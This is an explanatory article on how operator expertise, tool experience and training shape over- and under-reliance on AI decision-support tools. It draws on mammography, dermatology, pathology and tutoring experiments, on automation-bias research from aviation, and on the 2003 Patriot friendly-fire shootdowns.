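# Operator training and differences in expertise in the safe use of AI decision-support tools

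## What are AI decision-support tools, and what does their operator do?

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction, ranking, explanation or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. That person, such as a nurse, radiologist, air traffic controller or analyst, is the tool's operator. Because the operator remains in charge of the outcome, the same software, with the same error rate, can be safe when one person uses it and dangerous when another does.

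A mammogram classifier is a simple case. The software takes a breast X-ray and returns a score or marks a suspicious area. The radiologist looks at the same image and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. The output has a fixed form, and the radiologist can check it against the image.

A physician who asks a large language model (LLM) for a diagnosis gets a free-text answer. An LLM is trained on text and generates its answer from the text it receives, so the physician's wording of the case helps shape the advice. Any errors are written as fluently as the rest of the answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, cautions that users easily overlook invented statements because people tend to defer to automated aids.

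In a power grid, too much current on one line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. The tool GridOptions gives control-room operators a set of plans for relieving this congestion, and the operators choose among them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first tools of its kind in a working control room. Operators used to devise the plans themselves, and now they also have to judge plans that the tool proposes.

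In all of these settings, the operator weighs the output against other evidence, then accepts it, rejects it or looks further. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) call this "adoption" in *AI, Take the Wheel* and distinguish it from "delegation", where a person lets an AI system act without seeing its answer first. Decision support in the strict sense involves adoption, not delegation.

Designers can choose how much judgement to leave to the operator. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used interviews with clinicians to compare tools that recommend an action in time-critical medical events with tools that only bring information together. Clinicians liked plain recommendations. One said that a "medium risk" label would leave the real question open, "is it recommended, or is it not?" They also wanted to be free to ignore recommendations they thought were wrong, but worried about the legal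 consequences of doing so when the recommendation stays in the patient's record.

### Three kinds of expertise

"Experienced user" can mean any of three things. Domain expertise is skill at the task itself, without the tool. Tool experience is practice with a particular tool, including having seen it fail. AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to judge their output.

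A person can have a lot of domain expertise, tool experience or AI literacy and very little of the others. A radiologist who has read mammograms for thirty years has no tool experience when her hospital first installs a new classifier. A nurse two years out of training may know from night shifts which patients set off a particular alarm for no reason, but still be unable to explain how any such alarm works. An engineer who builds classifiers has the AI literacy that both of them lack, but cannot read a mammogram. Domain expertise remains useful when someone moves to another hospital, while a software update can make part of their tool experience out of date.

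Gor and colleagues found some evidence that people who are good at a task are not necessarily good at using AI for it. They ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, worked with AI teammates. On one type of question, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. A team's strength at trivia did not predict how well it used the AI. Middling teams best balanced trusting the AI with trusting their own judgment, while one strong team too often rejected correct AI answers and one weak team too often accepted wrong ones.

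The same tournaments offer some evidence of how people gain experience with a tool. At the start, the players knew nothing about the two AI systems except their nicknames. When the systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% of the time in the later rounds. Sessions lasted about two hours, too short for players to learn that much trivia, so the gain probably came from watching the systems succeed and fail. However, question themes also changed between rounds, and the sample was only nine teams.

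Doctors' AI literacy scores varied with AI training and use in one survey, but hardly at all with years in practice. *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,125 specialists with a questionnaire scored from 22 to 110. The median score was 83 for doctors with less than five years in practice, 81 for those with five to ten, and 82 for those with more. After adjustment for seniority and other factors, doctors trained in AI scored 7.6 points higher than those without training, and near-daily users of AI tools scored 8 points higher than rare users. The doctors rated themselves, so those who use AI every day may feel more competent without being any better at spotting a bad answer. Many doctors who have used AI don't consider themselves good at it. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial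 intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 physicians, found that 85.3% had used medical AI and 38.7% considered themselves good at it.

### Errors and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information or one's own judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the classifier marks harmless tissue and the radiologist recalls a patient whose image she would have passed without the tool. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the classifier leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist moves on to the next image.

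*Black Box Warning* describes a commission error that an LLM might cause, in which a physician starts antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient who has both HIV and a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both commission and omission errors in an experiment with software that warns prescribers about mistakes. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did without the software.

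Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A commission error is over-reliance by definition. An omission error is also over-reliance if the operator treats the absence of an alert as advice that all is well. The omission and commission scheme does not cover under-reliance, which can be just as harmful, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct mark and sends a woman with cancer home.

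Reliance is also different from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. People may follow a system they distrust because they have to, or because they have no time to do otherwise. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it may suggest the wrong cause and therefore the wrong remedy. Organisations that see over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason why an operator agrees with a faulty tool. The term is useful for counting what operators did, but it does not explain why they did it.

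### Origins in process control and aviation

Most of this vocabulary is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where automatic controllers had taken over the routine work. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator watches the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Monitoring is hard because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Manual skill also fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the plant behaves abnormally and the job requires more skill than usual. Checking the system's decisions is awkward too, because the company installed the system on the ground that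 it does the job better than the operator.

Bainbridge also noted that the people who monitored the automatic plants of her day had once run plants by hand, but their successors would lack that practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those in which people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias in simulated flight during the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target, reported waypoints and watched gauges. About half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong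 instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who had never had an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them.

Excessive faith in the aid does not easily explain this, because the students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Yet the students who most believed the aid made their answers more accurate also made more errors of both kinds. Skitka called this combination of findings somewhat contradictory.

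Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", which commonly follows too many false alarms. They used a third term, "abuse", for designers and managers automating a job without regard to the effect on the people left in it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined research on automation bias with older work on complacency, and traced both largely to how operators divide their attention.

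### Two operators with the same score

These distinctions matter for safety because two operators can be right equally often even though one corrects more of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 85 of 100 cases, and an operator who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one. Operator A follows 80 of the 85 right answers and corrects 6 of the 15 wrong ones. Operator B follows all 85 right answers but corrects only 1 wrong one. Both are right in 86 of the 100 cases (80 + 6 for A and 85 + 1 for B).

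| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 5 of 85 (6%) | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Score when the tool is right in 85% of cases | 86% | 86% |
| Score when the tool is right in 60% of cases | about 72% | about 63% |
| Score when the tool is right in 95% of cases | about 91% | about 95% |

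The operator's accuracy is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*), where *p* is the tool's accuracy, *u* is the operator's rate of under-reliance and *o* is the operator's rate of over-reliance. Suppose the tool's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner or begun to see different patients, while both operators' rates of under-reliance and over-reliance stay the same. A now scores 0.60 × 80/85 + 0.40 × 6/15, or about 72%. B scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 1/15, or about 63%. B's accuracy falls more than A's because B's original 86% came almost entirely from the tool.

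B does better than A when the tool is right in more than 85% of cases, because A then loses more by occasionally rejecting good advice than A gains by catching bad advice. The two tie at exactly 85%, and A does better below that. Real operators may also change their habits once they notice that a tool has got worse, but B has fewer chances to notice because B almost never disagrees with it.

Skitka's students behaved similarly. Those with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A manager who saw only the totals would have concluded that the aid was simply an improvement, without knowing that its users missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce. Students without the aid almost always caught those events.

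How often an operator agrees with the tool is no better as a summary. A agrees with it in 89 cases, but another operator who also agrees in 89 could score anywhere from 74%, by rejecting only right advice, to 96%, by rejecting only wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about a tool that is right two-thirds of the time, since people who follow it two-thirds of the time could in principle be right in every case.

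Overall accuracy doesn't show how an operator relies on the tool, so researchers who study reliance have to count cases of right and wrong advice separately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies test only whether a person and AI together do better than the person alone. Many others record the operator's own answer before showing the advice, which separates people who changed their minds from people who would have agreed anyway. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, looks only at cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. It measures over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that users switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right ones they did not switch to. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with similar objective counts, 20 of which had novice participants.

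## How does AI advice affect novices and experts differently?

Wrong AI advice makes both novices and experts less accurate, and in most experiments novices' accuracy falls more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard label that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for every image, apparently from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system so they could control when it was wrong. Its suggestions were right for all ten mammograms in a training set and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

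In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

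Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can mean a biopsy for a healthy woman. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have led readers to trust the tool sooner than they would trust a real one. The experiment compared accuracy with correct suggestions to accuracy with incorrect ones, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

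Radiologists who read with AI also make omission errors. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes another mammography experiment in which the typical reader caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed them. Readers also looked at the image less often and for less time in those cases. Some of the harm may therefore occur before radiologists weigh the AI's advice, because those who stop looking early have little evidence of their own to compare it with.

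A few years of training can make a large difference in how AI advice affects doctors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. They read 15 invented case reports, without images, that ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had one version with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, at least 33 percentage points away from the sound one, and no resident saw both. For each case, the residents chose between biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up and ordinary annual screening.

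| Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |

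Accuracy fell most in the malignant cases. Early-stage residents gave the right recommendation in 23 of 25 responses when the estimate was sound and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong. Advanced residents were right in 22 of 25 responses when the estimate was sound and in 24 of 25 when it was wrong.

The early-stage residents did notice a problem when the AI's estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in the estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was sound and 3 when it was wrong, while the advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1. Some residents also recognised a finding correctly but still followed the AI when recommending what to do about it. This happened in 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong and residents had chosen the right BI-RADS category.

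Residents in their fourth and fifth years lost almost nothing, which is odd given that radiologists with 15 years of practice lost 37 points. Differences in the materials may explain much of this. A written report states the findings in words, so a wildly wrong risk estimate stands out against them. On a mammogram, a shadow may plausibly fit two categories, and a wrong suggestion can lead the reader to pick the wrong one. The resident study was also small, and its participants filled in an online form without supervision, so they could have looked things up. The study is good evidence that junior residents are vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that senior residents are safe.

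### Lay people and doctors judging skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of expertise, with one experiment involving 623 members of the public and another involving 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

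Each member of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, once with AI advice and once without it. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of advice. One kind gave only a prediction and a confidence score. The others each added a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from an LLM.

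AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but it had opposite effects depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

| Advice shown to lay people | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
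| With LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Gains and losses both increase down the table, and in every row the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. The LLM's explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling when it was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose most with these explanations, because ten gains of 13.4 points outweigh two losses of 21.1. The overall differences between the four kinds of advice could be due to chance, but when the AI was wrong, LLM explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than bare predictions did.

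In one of the photographs, for example, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and the LLM explained that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was unusual, so a lay person who knows only that asymmetry is a bad sign has no reason to doubt the conclusion.

The primary care doctors, who had six years of experience on average, had a harder task. They had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from a much wider range of skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice left their accuracy almost unchanged, whatever explanation came with it. LLM explanations, which had helped lay people most, helped the doctors least. Advice with these explanations added 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for a prediction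 with no explanation, although this difference could be due to chance.

The two groups did different tasks, so the difference between them could be due to the tasks as much as the people. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and concluded that the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did.

### Checking an answer and borrowing one

In an interview for Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explained the difference. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's answer with it, so a bad explanation stands out. A non-expert has no prior opinion for the advice to contradict and uses the same explanation to form one.

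*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes how domain experts use AI tools that explain their output. Experts depend less on the explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often decide by looking at the raw data, and care more about how the system works in general.

Simple algebra shows why help and harm tend to go together for novices. Let *q* be a person's unaided accuracy, *r* the share of their own wrong answers that they give up for right advice, and *w* the share of their own right answers that they give up for wrong advice. Right advice then adds (1 − *q*)*r* to their accuracy, and wrong advice subtracts *qw*.

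An expert can have a high *r* (switching to advice that is right) and a low *w* (switching to advice that is wrong), because knowing the task gives reasons to accept one suggestion and reject another. A novice has fewer such reasons, so *r* and *w* are closer together. Whatever raises one will probably raise the other. Suppose a novice is right 60% of the time alone and switches in half of all disagreements, whether or not the advice is right. Good advice then raises accuracy by 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, and bad advice lowers it by 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 points. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time alone and, when the tool disagrees, gives up half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. Good advice then raises accuracy by 10 points and bad advice lowers it by 8. The novice gains twice as much as the expert when the tool is right and loses almost four times as much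 when it is wrong.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, another of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong model hurt lay users more than a right one helped them, and the example also explains why. People who are right more than half the time have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If they are as likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice as to correct a wrong one after good advice, a piece of bad advice lowers their accuracy more than a piece of good advice raises it.

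The doctors' resilience is less impressive for the same reason. Their unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so they had few right answers to lose. Following every piece of wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy on a typical set of cases by at most 11.5 points, while right advice could have raised it by up to 88.5. Doctors who checked the AI carefully would probably lose little accuracy, but so would doctors who mostly had no idea what the photograph showed.

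Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers came in cases where the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among medical students than among doctors. However, the task had hundreds of possible answers, so a student who ignored wrong advice and chose a different wrong diagnosis would still count as deferential, which could not happen with only two possible answers. The higher share may therefore reflect weaker knowledge as well as greater reliance on the AI.

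The evidence from lay people is easier to interpret because their task had only two possible answers. Without AI advice, deferential lay people were 65.8% accurate, and the others were 72.5% accurate. The definition of "deferential" accounts for some of this gap, since a more skilled person is more likely to correctly answer at least one of the two cases the AI got wrong. But the gap also fits the researchers' concern that AI advice most easily misleads the people who most need help.

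If experts are safer because they start with their own answer, showing them the advice first should make them less safe. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing some participants the AI's advice before they gave any answer. Among doctors who received LLM explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among lay people it was about eight points higher on average, which could be due to chance. In both groups, the order did not significantly affect accuracy once people had judged the image both with and without the AI. The final version's abstract uses the cautious phrase "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people may stay too close to the first answer they see.

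In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked the eye movements of 13 people playing a computer game in which they searched rooms for victims, avoided fire and unlocked doors. In two of three trials, they could ask an LLM for directions. With the LLM available, everyone looked less at the game and more at the chat window. However, the "experts" kept more of their attention on the game, and the time they spent looking at it fell less than half as much as it did for the "novices". Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as a habit of checking the LLM's directions against the scene.

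The researchers sorted participants by how well they tracked moving objects and found a target among similar shapes, so these experts did not need any experience of rescue work. The two groups performed about equally well in the game, and the experiment did not test wrong directions. The results support the idea that people differ in how much they keep looking at the evidence, but they cannot show that domain expertise causes the difference or that the extra looking prevents errors.

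### Experts who reject good advice

People who are willing to disagree with a tool may also reject its correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site to judge whether a tutor's response praised a student effectively. They counted praise as effective if it linked the student's success to effort instead of only saying "good job". All participants first completed a short training module. An LLM then labelled the responses, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%.

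Without AI labels, the tutors and non-tutors did about equally well, judging 69.6% and 71.4% of the responses correctly. With labels but no explanation, the tutors judged 70.3% correctly and the non-tutors 74.2%, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI.

The tutors gained so little because they resisted more of the good advice than non-tutors did, as well as more of the bad, and there was four times as much good advice as bad. When the AI was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and non-tutors 75.5%. When it was right, tutors were wrong 20.6% of the time and non-tutors 13.4%.

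Without AI advice, the tutors were no more accurate than the other group. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. They probably did not reject advice because they were better at judging praise. Confidence from their training or a different attitude to AI may have been the reason. The experiment shows that a professional background can make people more resistant to advice without making them better at choosing which advice to reject.

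The tutors were also less resistant to wrong advice when a written explanation appeared beside the AI's label. They were then wrong in 75.0% of the cases where the AI was wrong, up from 66.0% with the label alone, and no longer differed significantly from non-tutors. A fluent explanation can apparently persuade people with professional training too.

Doctors have also failed to benefit from a strong model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access missed most of the help it could have given. The scores alone don't show why. Some physicians may have rejected right answers, as the strong trivia team described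 earlier did, and others may have asked the model in ways that produced worse answers.

Expert doctors may have as much reason as novices to welcome advice that points to something they have missed. A small pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can appear on an X-ray as a line one millimetre wide. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. About half were general practitioners, and the rest were emergency medicine residents and specialists. The doctors first judged each X-ray without AI, then saw it with the AI's markings and decided whether to order a CT scan.

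In subtle cases, the doctors initially identified the pneumothorax 54.8% of the time. After seeing the markings, they had either identified it or ordered a scan in 85.0% of cases. The doctors had at first answered that there was no pneumothorax in 339 of their responses to these cases, and they then ordered a scan in 211 of those 339. Scan orders rose significantly at every professional level, including among specialists, which suggests that a good tool can help even experienced doctors with some cases they would otherwise miss.

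However, every AI output in this experiment was correct. A doctor who followed the tool's advice without thinking would have done perfectly, so the results cannot separate good judgement from blind agreement. About 30% of the responses were also logically inconsistent, as when a doctor said a pneumothorax was present and then said the AI had made a scan unnecessary. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI advice can help experts than that experts can use it safely.

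### How well does experience predict reliance?

In most of these comparisons, people with more domain expertise follow wrong advice less often. Among professionals, years of experience are a much less reliable predictor of who will follow wrong advice.

The best evidence that experience still matters within a profession comes from pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. These estimates matter because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Participants assessed 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, again with help from a working AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often substantially wrong on the others.

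The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully adopting its estimate), and the average was 0.51. They divided participants into four bands of experience, from less than five years to more than 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, or 0.18 from the bottom band to the top. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the experiment provides better evidence about differences among established pathologists than about beginners.

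The scale counts movement towards both right and wrong estimates. Like the tutors, an experienced pathologist who pays less attention to the AI could therefore avoid some of its errors but also lose some of its benefit.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI reversed a correct decision. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common genetic test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, participants who had been right on their own changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29, participants corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate. At this threshold, the AI caused more harmful reversals than helpful ones, even though it brought participants' estimates closer to the truth on average.

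The 7% rate can't be compared directly with the sharp drop in accuracy in the mammography experiment, so its smaller size is not evidence that working professionals using a real tool are fairly safe. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist had been wrong from the start, whereas Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy only for images with wrong suggestions. Both experiments tested professionals on a task from their own field, so neither can show whether they are safer there than with an unfamiliar task.

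Time pressure also increased the pathologists' reliance. With a ten-second countdown, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Harmful reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without the countdown. Experienced people may therefore rely on a tool more when they are short of time.

Experience does not always predict who benefits. In the eye-tracking experiment reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when the AI explained its predictions than with predictions alone. Among 61 dermatologists, the correlation between this gain and experience was only −0.08. They were all specialists and reported their own experience, so the result does not contradict the large differences between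 specialists and lay people. But a hospital could not have used experience to decide which of its dermatologists needed the explanations.

Ziadeh and Knoche found similar disagreement across the wider literature. Even among studies of tools that suggest a single answer for the user to accept or reject, results differed on whether domain experts showed automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute part of the confusion to vague descriptions of the task and the participants, and recommend that researchers report domain expertise, AI expertise and data analysis skill separately.

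The experiments described here used different definitions of "expert". In one, it meant a radiologist with more than 15 years of practice; in another, a resident who had finished a breast-imaging rotation; in a third, a tutor in their early twenties; and in the search-and-rescue game, a student who could spot things quickly. Most of the experiments grouped people by domain expertise or a rough substitute for it, so they provide little evidence about the effects of AI literacy or tool experience.

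In the studies Sánchez reviewed, the evidence that reliance on AI harms doctors' performance came from single experiments, small samples or designs without randomisation, and he concluded that it cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is. Many experiments also make the tool wrong far more often than a good product would be, and ask people to judge isolated images or written cases without a patient to examine or a colleague to consult. The direction of the difference between novices and experts is fairly consistent when the gap in skill is wide, but its size varies too much between tasks for a hospital to apply a figure from mammography to its own staff.

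## What must an operator know besides the interface?

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The crews could work their equipment and had passed the Army's drills, but their training had not taught them which mistakes the system tended to make. One officer gave an order without realising what the system would do in response.

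### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them as aircraft, ballistic missiles or other threats. In semi-automatic mode, which is decision support in the sense used here, the computer picks out targets but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Tornado's flight path met the criteria a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer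 automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry put the time for the decision at about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led its work on Patriot crews after the shootdowns, puts it at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the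 Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Within two weeks, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, but with the batteries in automatic mode, readying a launcher meant firing it. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

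In both cases the crews largely did what the Army had taught them. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigation concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures.

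Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, but Hawley found that the crews' training and procedures never included this information. He also quotes the Army's classified board of inquiry, which criticised training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". A crew can perform such drills perfectly without meeting a case in which the computer is wrong, and may then think it is ready because it performs them well. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if a person has to approve each launch.

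The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved only nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. The board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley quotes the board's classified report, which recommends practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

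Inadequate training was only one cause of the accidents. The board also blamed unreliable friend-or-foe equipment and poor links between air-defence systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accidents to the way the Army bought software, with operators giving feedback only when the design was nearly finished and hard to change. By this account, better training could at best have compensated for a badly designed tool. Hawley largely agrees, and he thought the Army's inquiry was wrong to recommend a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case.

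*Machine Failing* also reports that operators knew friend-or-foe identification was unreliable. If so, this knowledge did not protect them when they had little time and no other source of information. Most of the public detail about the training comes from Hawley, who had warned the Army about such accidents in 1992 and may have wanted to see his warnings confirmed. But the British inquiry also criticised the training, which makes that part of his account more credible.

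### Aegis and Asiana 214

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a system with similar capabilities. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft and warned them that friend-or-foe equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can make operators more or less inclined to defer to the same kind of technology.

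Sceptical operators can make terrible mistakes too. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. According to *Machine Failing*, the display did not show the rate of climb, so sailors had to compare altitude readings from different moments during combat. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it does not show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. Still, the accident shows that operators need to know how to read the evidence as well as when to doubt the tool.

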